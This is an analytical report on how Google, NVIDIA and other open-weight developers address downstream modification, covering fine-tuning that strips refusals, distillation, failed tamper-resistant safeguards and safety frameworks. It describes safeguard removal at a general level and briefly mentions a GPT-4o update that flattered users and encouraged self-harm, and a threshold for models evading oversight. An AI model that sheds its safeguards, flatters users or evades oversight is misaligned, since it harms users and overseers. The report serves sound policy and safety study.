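# How Google, NVIDIA, Mistral and Chinese open-weight developers address downstream modification

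## What downstream modification is and what it means to address it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights: the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. Google publishes models of this kind under the name Gemma, NVIDIA under the name Nemotron, and the Chinese company Alibaba under the name Qwen. Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Zhipu in China publish open-weight models too. (Zhipu also goes by Z.ai, and its models are called GLM.)

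Downstream modification is any change that a third party makes to a released model. Most of it is harmless, and much of it is the reason developers publish weights. For example, a company might adapt a model to its own documents, or a university lab might adapt one to a rare language. The same access lets a user remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer cannot prevent this or withdraw the model after release, so it has to do most of the work of addressing modification beforehand.

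### Open weights and the ways to change them

"Open weights" is a narrower idea than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, explains that open source traditionally means that code, data and methods are all public, while many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, but they can still alter it because that takes little more than the weights.

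The most common way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text (pretraining), which gives it most of its knowledge. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples that shape its behaviour, such as following instructions, keeping to the question and declining to help build a weapon. Anyone else who has the weights can use the same technical process to train the model further and change that behaviour.

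Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, for instance by averaging them, and needs no training. Distillation trains a second model to imitate the outputs of a first. The second model can learn the first's skills without its refusals, depending on which outputs the person training it selects. Distillation needs only outputs, so closed models can be distilled too. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Zhipu did not comment on the claim. Developers of open-weight models can't stop distillation by closing an account, because the person distilling doesn't need one.

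### Why safeguards fail once a user holds the weights

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. The developer can train it into the weights, so that the model refuses, or add it around the model as a filter, a separate program that reads the request or the answer and can block it. Companies that offer a model through their own website or API (the interface through which other software calls the model) commonly use both, and they can also watch for misuse and ban customers. Safeguard removal here covers any modification that makes a model stop refusing, as well as a user simply choosing to run the model without its filters.

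*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) gives the fullest recent account of the problem. It covers filters only briefly. A filter is separate software that runs next to the model, so users who run the model on their own hardware can leave it switched off. According to the Russian-language news report *Мistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral told users of its Mistral Large 4 that the protections on its API do not automatically come with the downloaded weights, and that teams hosting the model themselves must supply their own.

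A downloaded model keeps the refusals trained into its weights, but refusal training mostly changes whether the model answers and has much less effect on the knowledge in those weights. A modest amount of further training can undo the refusals without removing the knowledge. That knowledge came from pretraining, and Casper and colleagues point out that it is hard to remove once it is there. They report that attackers have consistently undone state-of-the-art safety training, and also "unlearning" methods meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning (a step is one small update of the weights).

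Researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive deliberate modification of the weights. They often report that these safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attack the safeguards, the best hold for several hundred training steps. One step can use many examples, so the gap may be smaller than the numbers suggest. Methods that last longer tend to make the model lose some general knowledge and fluency.

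Keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data has worked better, since light fine-tuning cannot uncover knowledge that the model never acquired. Some models built this way have resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps. The approach seems to work when a developer filters out a whole scientific domain and to fail for simple dispositions such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt at it on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss did not work. A model with no knowledge of biological threats could also still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer, a gap that no one has closed. Nobody knows whether filtering can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge in hacking, where attack and defence draw on the same skills.

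Attacks on a model's safeguards cost little. *Public Safety*, part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites a 2023 estimate by Gade and colleagues that stripping the safety training from a mid-sized Meta model cost less than $200. Casper and colleagues write that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. These figures cover computing, but it is less clear what suitable training data would cost someone who wants to add a dangerous skill rather than remove a refusal. Casper and colleagues leave open whether data could become a real bottleneck. They judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can hope only to make the work onerous.

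People have fine-tuned open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and thousands of these variants are now in circulation. Among image models, modified open-weight systems have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

People sometimes remove safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed the loss. A firm that tunes a model for customer service could ship one that refuses less than the original and never find out. This matters for any developer that hands responsibility for safety to whoever fine-tunes the model, because they may not know that anything has changed.

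A developer that keeps its weights private can offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers adapt the model on the developer's own service while the developer inspects their data, mixes in safety examples and keeps its filters running. Researchers have bypassed the safeguards on such services too, but the developer can still see what happens and respond.

The developer of a closed model can also withdraw a bad version. Casper and colleagues compare two cases at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. A developer can make an open-weight model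 harder to find by no longer distributing it, but has no reliable way to reach the copies that already exist.

Whether open release is a mistake depends on how much a stripped model adds to what an attacker can already do. People also jailbreak closed models by wording a request so that the model answers despite its training. NTIA framed the question as one of marginal risk, meaning how much more harm open models make possible than closed models and a search engine do. It also described the benefits of open models. Defenders can run them on sensitive data without sending it to another company, outside researchers can find and repair flaws, and auditors can check a developer's claims. At the time, the agency judged that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than sources already on the internet.

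That last judgement, that the model is too weak to matter, no longer holds for every open release, though the benefits remain. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, and developers of closed models have been reporting that theirs approach critical risk thresholds. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on cyber and biology tasks.

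### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A developer would naturally explain how it handles downstream modification in its safety framework, its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what must be in place before it releases a model. Frameworks differ, but usually the developer picks a few ways a model could cause grave harm, such as help with biological weapons or automated hacking, and sets a capability threshold for each (Google calls these Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs). It then tests its models against the thresholds. If a model crosses one, the developer applies mitigations and judges whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer withholds the model.

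Two parts of this procedure, elicitation and the estimate of residual risk, bear directly on modification. Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to bring out the most a model can do, with fine-tuning if necessary. If a model scores low on a test because it refuses the questions, the score is a poor guide to what it would do with its refusals removed. When a developer releases weights, the estimate of residual risk should not count mitigations that work only on the developer's own servers.

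Most published frameworks stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text that sixteen companies had agreed to, as the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The policy archive AGORA keeps the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to assess risks before deployment, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how their mitigations would keep risks below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below them.

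The text doesn't mention open weights or fine-tuning, and it discusses weights only in terms of keeping unreleased ones secure. But signatories agree to consider "foreseeable use and misuse" and how well their mitigations work against it. Safeguard removal is highly foreseeable, so a strict reader would say the promise already covers it. A developer could reply that the commitments apply only to "frontier" models, those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and therefore don't cover a small open model.

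Four of the six developers signed. The UK government listed Google, Mistral and Zhipu among the original sixteen signatories, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on February 7, 2025 that NVIDIA was joining with Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek are on neither list, but DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a separate Chinese document, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a strong similarity between these commitments and the international efforts.

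METR, a research nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, tracks which companies have published safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in December 2025, including Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and NVIDIA, but not Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu. METR's companion page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Mistral and Zhipu as companies that had signed in Seoul but had yet to publish. An earlier copy of that page listed NVIDIA the same way, so NVIDIA published its framework later than the others.

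The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best check on policies published since then. In it, the nonprofit and a panel of experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The index still found no published framework at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. It urged Mistral to publish a "full" framework, so Mistral may already have a partial one. A year earlier, Özcan and colleagues had found that Mistral had a framework for moderating inputs but no further testing of capabilities.

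| Developer | Seoul commitments | Framework on METR's list, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed May 2024 | Yes | Framework updated |
| NVIDIA | Signed February 2025 | Yes | Not among the companies graded |
| Mistral | Signed May 2024 | No | Urged to publish a full framework |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Signed May 2024 | No | No published framework |
| Alibaba | Not a signatory | No | No published framework |
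| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | No | No published framework |

A company's place on the list is weak evidence that it addresses downstream modification. METR breaks the policies down into nine common elements. Google's policy contains all nine, while NVIDIA's contains five and lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, full elicitation and a schedule for evaluations. None of the nine is specifically about what third parties do to a released model. The closest, security for model weights, is meant to prevent theft, but open-weight developers publish their weights. A company can therefore include all nine elements without having considered what its open models will do after someone retrains them.

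### Five levels of response

The sections below compare the six developers on that narrower question, using a five-level scale. The scale is this reference's own; METR, the Future of Life Institute and the developers do not use it. The examples are hypothetical.

1. Silence. A developer publishes a model report with refusal rates for the model as shipped and leaves out retraining altogether.
2. Acknowledgement. A developer writes in its documentation that fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals. It has run no test of this and asks nothing of the user.
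3. Terms that forbid or assign responsibility. A developer releases a model under a licence that prohibits use in weapons work, and adds that anyone who fine-tunes the model must do their own safety testing.
4. Assessment of the modified model. Before release, a developer trains the refusals out of its own model, measures how much help the result gives with dangerous biology, and publishes what it found. OpenAI did something close to this in 2025, when it fine-tuned gpt-oss adversarially before release to estimate the worst case, the only such test of a frontier open-weight model that Casper and colleagues knew of.
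5. Safeguards or release conditions that take modification into account. A developer strips a field of dangerous science from the pretraining data so that there is less for fine-tuning to bring back, or adopts a rule that it will withhold the weights whenever its own retrained version crosses a threshold.

A developer may reach different levels in different documents. Its rating is the highest level that its public record supports for the weights people can download. Even strong protections on a hosted service do not raise that rating. The scale also does not measure danger, since a weak model may be harmless even if its developer says nothing about modification, and a very capable one may remain risky after a careful assessment.

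The largest step is from the third level to the fourth. A developer can meet the first three levels through written documents alone, without learning how its model behaves after modification. Claiming the fifth level without the fourth, by announcing a tamper-resistant model without reporting any test attacks on it, warrants some suspicion because defences of this kind have so far failed when other people tested them.

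## Whether Google's safety framework covers Gemma

Google has said little about how its Frontier Safety Framework applies to Gemma, its family of open-weight models. The framework covers Google's most capable models, currently Gemini, and Gemma is smaller and weaker. Google can choose to check weaker models against the framework's thresholds, but it has published no result of such a check for Gemma 4, the current generation. Google reasons that a thorough assessment of a stronger model usually gives enough assurance about a weaker one. This is sound while the stronger model is clearly below the thresholds, but Google's newest Gemini model may no longer be.

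### The framework's wording on released weights

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times since. Version 1.0 set out two kinds of mitigation (Google DeepMind, 2024). Security mitigations keep outsiders from stealing the weights. Deployment mitigations, such as refusal training and filters, keep users from reaching a model's dangerous capabilities.

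In version 1.0 of its safety framework, Google wrote that the "release of model weights may enable the removal of any safeguards", and that bad actors could then gain access to whatever critical capabilities the model has. It gave this as a reason to protect the weights from theft, in the passage on security. Version 1.0 has no rule for weights that Google itself publishes.

Two other details in that version could have led to one. Google offered its deployment mitigations for "models and their descendants", and a fine-tuned copy is a descendant in the ordinary sense, though Google may have meant only its own derivatives. The highest level of deployment mitigation called for strong confidence that nobody could access a capability at all, and Google noted that how to achieve this was still an open research problem. Open weights would need a tamper-resistant safeguard to meet that level. Google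 later replaced these levels with a review process and dropped the phrase about descendants.

Version 2.0, which Google DeepMind (2025) published in February 2025, was the first to include a clause on open release. In it, Google recommended a level of security for each CCL, using a scale that the research institute RAND devised for protecting weights, and said it might adjust a recommendation if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Version 3.0 (Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025), from September 2025, uses the same words in its rules for accepting a model's risk, and version 3.1 (Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), dated April 17, 2026, keeps them.

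For a model at a misuse CCL, versions 3.0 and 3.1 both list one condition on deployment mitigations and another on security. The clause on open release is a way to meet only the security condition. Even if Google judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, it must still find that its deployment mitigations have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions with the words "for example", which left room to accept a risk on other grounds. Google removed those words in version 3.1.

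| Version | Models Google undertakes to assess | Treatment of open release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Frontier models, periodically | No rule; release of weights appears only as a reason to prevent theft |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Its "most powerful frontier models" | Google may adjust the recommended security level if benefits outweigh risks |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Each new frontier model | The same judgement can also meet the security condition, in a list of examples |
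| 3.1, April 2026 | Each new frontier model, with an optional check for weaker ones | The same judgement can meet the security condition, and the list is no longer one of examples |

Version 3.1 is the newest framework version listed on Google DeepMind's safety page. Later coverage doesn't point to a successor either. In September 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) described changes that Google had made in April.

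In version 3.1, Google also changed the sentence about removing safeguards, which now refers to "the release or unauthorized modification" of weights. The passage is about protecting Google's own copies from tampering, not about downstream fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes Gemma 4 has Google's permission, because the model is released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

### From a capability threshold to a release decision

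Under version 3.1, Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, though it may skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers. The assessment relies mainly on "early warning evaluations", which test for particular ways the model could cause harm. Each CCL has an alert threshold slightly below it, and a model that reaches this threshold triggers closer analysis and a response plan. If the model has reached the CCL itself, Google's staff must develop safeguards, test them, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that this risk is acceptable. A governance body inside Google then decides whether the release can go ahead.

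Version 3.1 also introduced a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for capabilities that could lead to harm that is "significant but not severe". Google has set two so far. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of an attack causing that level of harm. The other covers a model's ability to notice how people are using it and to get around basic oversight. A model at a TCL needs an assessment of residual risk and internal approval, but no safety case. For open models, the CBRN TCL is more relevant than the CCL because a small model would reach it well before the CCL.

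If a model reaches no threshold, Google deems its risk acceptable for deployment, and it makes no distinction here between hosted and open releases. The evaluators' effort to bring out a model's capabilities therefore matters a great deal, because an open model that scores just below a threshold may cross it after someone else trains it further. Google writes that it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", meaning software tools around the model, more computing time per answer, and other aids, but it does not name fine-tuning. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google said it was still working on a related problem, estimating what attackers could get from its models given the growing number of ways to enhance a model after training.

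In version 3.1, Google says its evaluations must be conservative because other actors may put much more effort into eliciting capabilities than Google puts into assessing risk. This comes close to describing the position of an open-weight developer. Google says the worry doesn't apply to research on AI itself, where it expects no outside group to try harder than it does. It can't assume the same about hacking or biology, where thousands of people might work on the same downloaded weights for years.

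For a model that has reached a misuse threshold, the security condition would normally rule out open release, because Google cannot protect published weights from theft. The clause on benefits and risks removes that obstacle. The deployment condition is harder to meet. Google's examples of deployment mitigations are safety training, monitoring, account moderation, detecting and patching jailbreaks, verifying users, and bug bounties. Only the safety training remains in a downloaded model, and fine-tuning can undo it.

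Google tells its assessors to consider how likely it is that mitigations will be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". For an open release, an honest assessment would have to include fine-tuning, which would leave a model at a CCL with almost no deployment mitigations to count. But Google's example of evidence for success is a good refusal rate together with resistance to jailbreaks, and both describe the model as released, before anyone modifies it. An assessor who relied on them could approve an open model whose safeguards anyone can remove in an afternoon.

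The more likely way for such a model to pass is by comparison with what other companies have released. Google reasons that if another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing its own adds little risk. NTIA took this marginal-risk approach in 2024, and it has considerable merit, since withholding Gemma would not make anyone safer if an equally dangerous model from another company were easy to download. However, it also means that the least careful capable developer sets the standard for everyone else, and if several developers reason this way, each can cite the others' releases to justify its own. Google concedes a version of this when it writes that its security recommendations will be of limited use unless the whole field adopts them.

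The clause on open release also covers models that speed up AI research, up to one that could fully automate the work of any research team at Google. For that level, Google recommends RAND's security level 4 and warns that unrestricted access could be catastrophic if no effective defence exists. Publishing the weights of such a model seems hard to justify, whatever the benefit. As written, the exception has no upper limit, though Google may simply have repeated standard wording.

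Only Google employees apply the exception. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the TCLs and the stronger security standard, but called the new governance section thin and noted that the framework still depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Outsiders can see which safeguards Google adds to hosted models and try to break them, but Google has not committed to publishing how it weighs the benefits and risks of an open release, so outsiders could not check that decision.

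### Which models count as frontier

These processes all start with a "frontier" model, a term that version 3.1 is the first to define in a glossary. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Google's safety page describes frontier models as the company's most powerful foundation models. The definition does not depend on whether a model's weights are open.

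The definition compares a model with Google's other models, whereas the CCLs describe fixed levels of danger. Suppose Gemini reaches the CCL for cyberattacks one year, and two years later Google has a much stronger Gemini and an open Gemma as capable as the earlier Gemini. That Gemma would be well behind Google's best model and so arguably outside the framework, even though the earlier Gemini had needed a full safety case. Gemma can improve every year and remain out of scope, as long as Gemini improves at least as fast.

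Google writes that it "may also apply" a lighter check to models that are not on the frontier, to find out whether they need the full assessment. The check is based on a model's origin, size, modality and general benchmark scores, and it would suit Gemma well. But Google doesn't commit to doing it or to publishing the outcome.

Google's marketing suggests that Gemma 4 does "near" Google's best. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, promises "frontier intelligence" in its heading for the three larger models, and the model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, claims "frontier-level performance at each size". The words "at each size" probably matter most, since Google is comparing Gemma with models of similar size. The largest Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, while some rival open models have over a trillion.

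*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) gives a more useful comparison from Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers and the votes produce a rating. In June 2026, the 31-billion-parameter model was rated 1451 and ranked 43rd overall. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, was rated 1508, and the best open model, Zhipu's GLM 5.1, was rated 1475. Gemma is clearly behind the leaders, but the gap is not large enough to put it obviously outside the framework. Google doesn't define how close counts as near, and Arena votes reflect which answers people like, so they are a weak guide to whether a model could help with an attack.

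The framework could also cover Gemma as a version of Gemini. Google treats two models as versions of the same one if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. It builds Gemma 4 from the "research and technology" behind Gemini 3, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Gemini 3's assessment therefore does not formally cover Gemma 4, which would have needed its own if it had counted as a frontier model.

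### What Google has reported about Gemma

Google published its first Gemma report in early 2024, before the framework existed. The Gemma Team acknowledged in the report that it could not prevent bad actors from fine-tuning the model for malicious purposes and that the release was irreversible. The team still expected the release to have a negligible effect on overall risk, because larger systems were already available to the public.

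Later that year, Google tested Gemma 2 directly for dangerous capabilities. The tests covered hacking challenges, persuasion, and tasks that would help a model copy itself and acquire resources.

Google narrowed its testing with Gemma 3 in March 2025. In the technical report, it justified this with the heuristic that thorough evaluation of a more capable model often provides enough assurance for less capable ones. It would keep in-depth tests for models that might present a heightened risk. Because Gemma 3 had become better at science, Google tested the model's knowledge of CBRN weapons, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and concluded that it was low. Google also cited the Frontier Safety Framework and said it was upholding its commitments under it.

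A low score on a multiple-choice knowledge test is some evidence that both the released model and a fine-tuned version lack that knowledge, because fine-tuning adds knowledge less easily than it removes refusals. The evidence is incomplete, since someone could still supply the missing material, and recognising the right answer in a list is a different skill from guiding a person through laboratory work.

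Google's reporting on Gemma 4 is even less detailed. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, published in July 2026, about three months after the model, states that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". For the framework, it cites Google's 2024 blog post announcing version 1.0, although version 3.1 had been out since April. It describes evaluations for child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment, and reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models and "minimal policy violations", without giving figures. It includes no results for any CCL or TCL, no CBRN test like the one for Gemma 3, and no test of a fine-tuned version.

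Google's claim that Gemma 4 underwent the same safety evaluations as Gemini could mean two things, and it isn't clear from the public documents which is right. Google may have run its full set of dangerous-capability tests on Gemma 4 and published none of the results. Or by "safety evaluations" it may mean the content tests it then describes. The second meaning would be consistent with the heuristic from Gemma 3, under which Google wouldn't expect to run the full set on Gemma at all.

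Google ran its tests without safety filters, which is the right choice for an open model. But the model still refused requests as it was trained to. The low number of violations therefore shows that Google's safety training worked, but not what the model could do without it.

Google publishes each Gemma 4 model in a pretrained version, before the training that makes it an assistant, and in the instruction-tuned version that it tested. Google filtered the pretrained version's training data but did not train it to refuse requests, so users who start from it have no refusals to remove. It is awkward to use without further training because it continues text instead of answering questions, but people who intend to fine-tune a model often start from it. Hugging Face counted about 803,000 downloads of the pretrained 31-billion-parameter model in a single month.

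Google's filtering of training data could in principle be a safeguard that survives modification. Google removed child sexual abuse material at several stages, removed certain personal information, and filtered for quality and safety in line with its policies. It doesn't report removing material on dangerous biology or any other scientific field, although outside research has found that this kind of filtering lasts best. It also doesn't report testing whether attacks on the filtered model could restore what was removed.

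Google leaves much of the remaining work to the people who build on Gemma. It encourages them on the model card to add content safeguards suited to their own products and to keep monitoring for bias during fine-tuning. Google says in the technical report that it remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage". It can examine publicly posted variants, but it cannot see copies on people's own machines. It also promises to share models only when confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". This is a stronger promise than the framework's, which requires only that benefits outweigh risks. Fine-tuning to remove refusals is among the most foreseeable risks of an open model, so Google presumably took it into account, but it has not published its reasoning.

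Google also says on the product page that Gemma 4 undergoes the same "infrastructure security protocols" as its proprietary models. This helps assure companies that nobody tampered with the weights before release, but it doesn't affect what anyone does to them afterwards.

By June 2026 Google had expanded the Gemma 4 family with DiffusionGemma, which generates text differently, by gradually refining a whole passage. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites a separate model card for it. Google has to decide for each new member of the family whether an earlier assessment still applies.

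### Whether Gemini's assessment can stand in for Gemma's

The heuristic from the Gemma 3 report is the best argument for leaving Gemma outside the framework. Its premises are that the framework exists to catch severe risks, which come from the most capable models, that Gemma is less capable than Gemini, and that Google has already assessed Gemini. The conclusion is that Gemma cannot pose a severe risk that Google has missed.

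The first premise is reasonable unless the standard for "most capable" rises while the capability needed for an attack stays the same. The second is almost certainly true of any Gemma compared with the Gemini of its own generation, since Google would have little reason to give away its best model and a 31-billion-parameter model holds less than a large one. The argument depends on exactly what Google found when it assessed Gemini.

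A little notation helps here. Let c(M) be the most dangerous help that anyone could get from a model M once its safeguards are gone, and let T be the level at which that help becomes a severe risk. Then if

c(Gemma) ≤ c(Gemini) and c(Gemini) < T,

it follows that c(Gemma) < T. The safeguards drop out of the calculation. If a bare Gemini couldn't help with a severe attack, a bare Gemma can't either, and it makes no difference that one sits behind filters and the other doesn't.

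Google's tests of Gemini can stand in for tests of Gemma only if two conditions hold. First, Gemini's refusals must not have led Google to underestimate the model's capability. Second, Gemma must be behind Gemini by more than outsiders can make up by fine-tuning it. Gemma was probably far enough behind in 2024, when open models were much weaker, but only a test of a fine-tuned Gemma would show whether it still is.

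For Gemma 4, the relevant model is Gemini 3 Pro, which belongs to the generation Gemma 4 is built on. Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0 of the framework and concluded, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, that it had not reached any CCL. This result gives the argument real support for severe harms, but less for the harms that TCLs cover, because Google introduced TCLs about five months after the assessment. A model can be below the CCL for biological weapons but above the TCL.

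The argument fails once Gemini reaches a capability threshold, or comes so close that Google can't rule it out. Google may then justifiably release Gemini anyway because its safeguards make the residual risk acceptable. But the assessment no longer shows that Gemini's capabilities are below the threshold. It shows that Gemini's risk is acceptable with safeguards that Gemma's users don't have.

Google may have reached this point in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in its summary of the frontier safety assessment, could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Google's response relies heavily on hosting the model itself. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on safeguards that operate while the model is answering, on monitoring and account enforcement after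 launch, and on "trusted access", which gives approved users more access than the general public. Google restricted the model to members of its Fairwind Program for about two weeks. It then opened access worldwide with three layers of real-time protection, according to the Italian news report *Gemini 4 Argon* from Punto Informatico. One analyses the request and the surrounding conversation, another uses components inside the model to detect harmful requests that look innocent, and a third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that turns dangerous.

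None of these would apply to someone who downloads a future Gemma built from Gemini 4 technology, so Argon's approval cannot replace an assessment of that Gemma. Google would have to show separately that the smaller model was below the thresholds.

Gemma may not stay below them for long. According to the data company Kili Technology, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put open-weight models about four months behind the closed frontier over the first five months of 2026. Casper and colleagues cite earlier estimates of six to twelve months. Epoch's figure describes the best open models, and Gemma trails those, so its lag is probably longer. Even if it were twice as long, a Gemma model would match a given Gemini model within about eight months. The figure also concerns general capability, and a model can lag more in biology than in coding.

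Gemma's recent progress supports the same conclusion. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest Gemma 3 scored 42.4% and the largest Gemma 4 scores 84.3%. The score on a set of hard command-line tasks rose from 4% to 36%, and the competitive programming rating rose from 110 to 2150. Part of the improvement comes from Gemma 4's thinking mode, which Gemma 3 lacked and which lets the model reason at length before it answers, but attackers can use that mode too. These tests don't measure help with weapons, but they do suggest that Google's finding of low CBRN knowledge in Gemma 3 is a poor basis for assuming the same of Gemma 4. Better science scores prompted an extra test in 2025, and by that standard the case for one was stronger with Gemma 4.

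A defender of Google could reply that much of the difficulty in making a biological weapon lies in detailed, obscure knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. Google's own figures fit this. Between the 31-billion and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 models, the score on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, falls only from 85.2% to 77.2%, but the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, falls from 19.5% to 5.2%. If knowledge drops this steeply with size, Gemma may be much further behind Gemini in biology than its general scores suggest. Hacking depends more on coding and persistence, and a model can look up much of the knowledge it lacks, so the argument is weaker there.

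Google's other defence, which it used for the first Gemma, is that stronger models are already available. In 2024 those were mostly closed models with their own safeguards, so they weren't a fair comparison for an open model whose safeguards anyone can remove. The argument is better in 2026, because several open models rank above Gemma 4 on Arena, and an attacker with enough hardware would choose one of those. Fewer people have that hardware, though. GLM 5.1 has 744 billion parameters, whereas the compressed version of Gemma's largest model needs about 19 gigabytes of memory and can run on a single high-end consumer graphics card. A model that needs less hardware to run usually needs less to retrain as well, so Gemma could still be useful to attackers who lack the hardware for larger models.

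Google could replace most of this inference with a measurement. It already has early warning evaluations for Gemini, and OpenAI's adversarial test of gpt-oss is a precedent. Running the same evaluations on a Gemma 4 model with its refusals trained out would show directly whether it is below the CCLs and the newer TCLs. If it is far below them, the test would have little downside for Google and would greatly strengthen its case for open release.

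## NVIDIA's risk framework and the limits of controlled fine-tuning

NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron family of open-weight models. In its safety framework, it makes one promise about fine-tuning, which applies only to frontier models fine-tuned in NVIDIA's own software. NVIDIA said it was not building frontier models. Someone who downloads a Nemotron model can also retrain it with other tools, which the promise doesn't cover.

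*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out NVIDIA's risk framework, which has applied since August 2025. The framework covers all of NVIDIA's AI products, from programs that monitor stock in shops to parts of self-driving cars. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a newer version.

### How NVIDIA scores a model's risk

NVIDIA starts with a preliminary assessment while it is still designing a product. Staff rate the product on its intended use, its capabilities and how autonomously it operates, and the highest of these ratings becomes its model risk (MR) score, which runs from MR1 to MR5. For example, a product for retail rates MR1 on intended use, one for transportation MR3 and one for defence MR4. On capabilities, plain text generation rates MR2, a wide variety of distinct capabilities MR4, and a wide variety of "undefined" capabilities MR5.

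The score determines who has to approve the product. At MR1 and MR2, engineers only document their test results. At MR3 they also document their mitigations, and NVIDIA reviews these periodically. A product at MR4 needs a detailed risk assessment and the approval of a business unit leader, while one at MR5 needs the approval of an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee.

Two of the criteria, use and autonomy, fit open weights poorly because they depend on what users do with the model after downloading it. A model with no intended industry rates MR1 on use, even though some of its users may work in defence. A model that only answers requests through an API rates MR1 on autonomy, but a user can build the same weights into an agent that acts without anyone's approval, which would rate MR5. NVIDIA repeats an assessment when a component changes significantly or operating conditions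 change, but it cannot know about most changes that other people make.

The preliminary score suits open weights in one respect, because ordinary mitigations cannot lower it. A self-driving car's perception module stays at MR3 even if its perception is perfect. The score therefore describes the product without its safeguards, which is the right approach for an open model. The one exception is that NVIDIA can lower a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and then technically restricting it to those conditions. No such restriction would hold for a general-purpose model that people run on their own machines, so NVIDIA should not use the exception for such a model.

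In the detailed assessment, staff describe the product's use, identify hazards, score each hazard, choose controls and then evaluate the remaining risk. They draw the hazards from a collection that NVIDIA built partly from public databases of AI incidents. For frontier models, they also consider hazards that may or may not be present. NVIDIA names four of these: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, discrimination at scale, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

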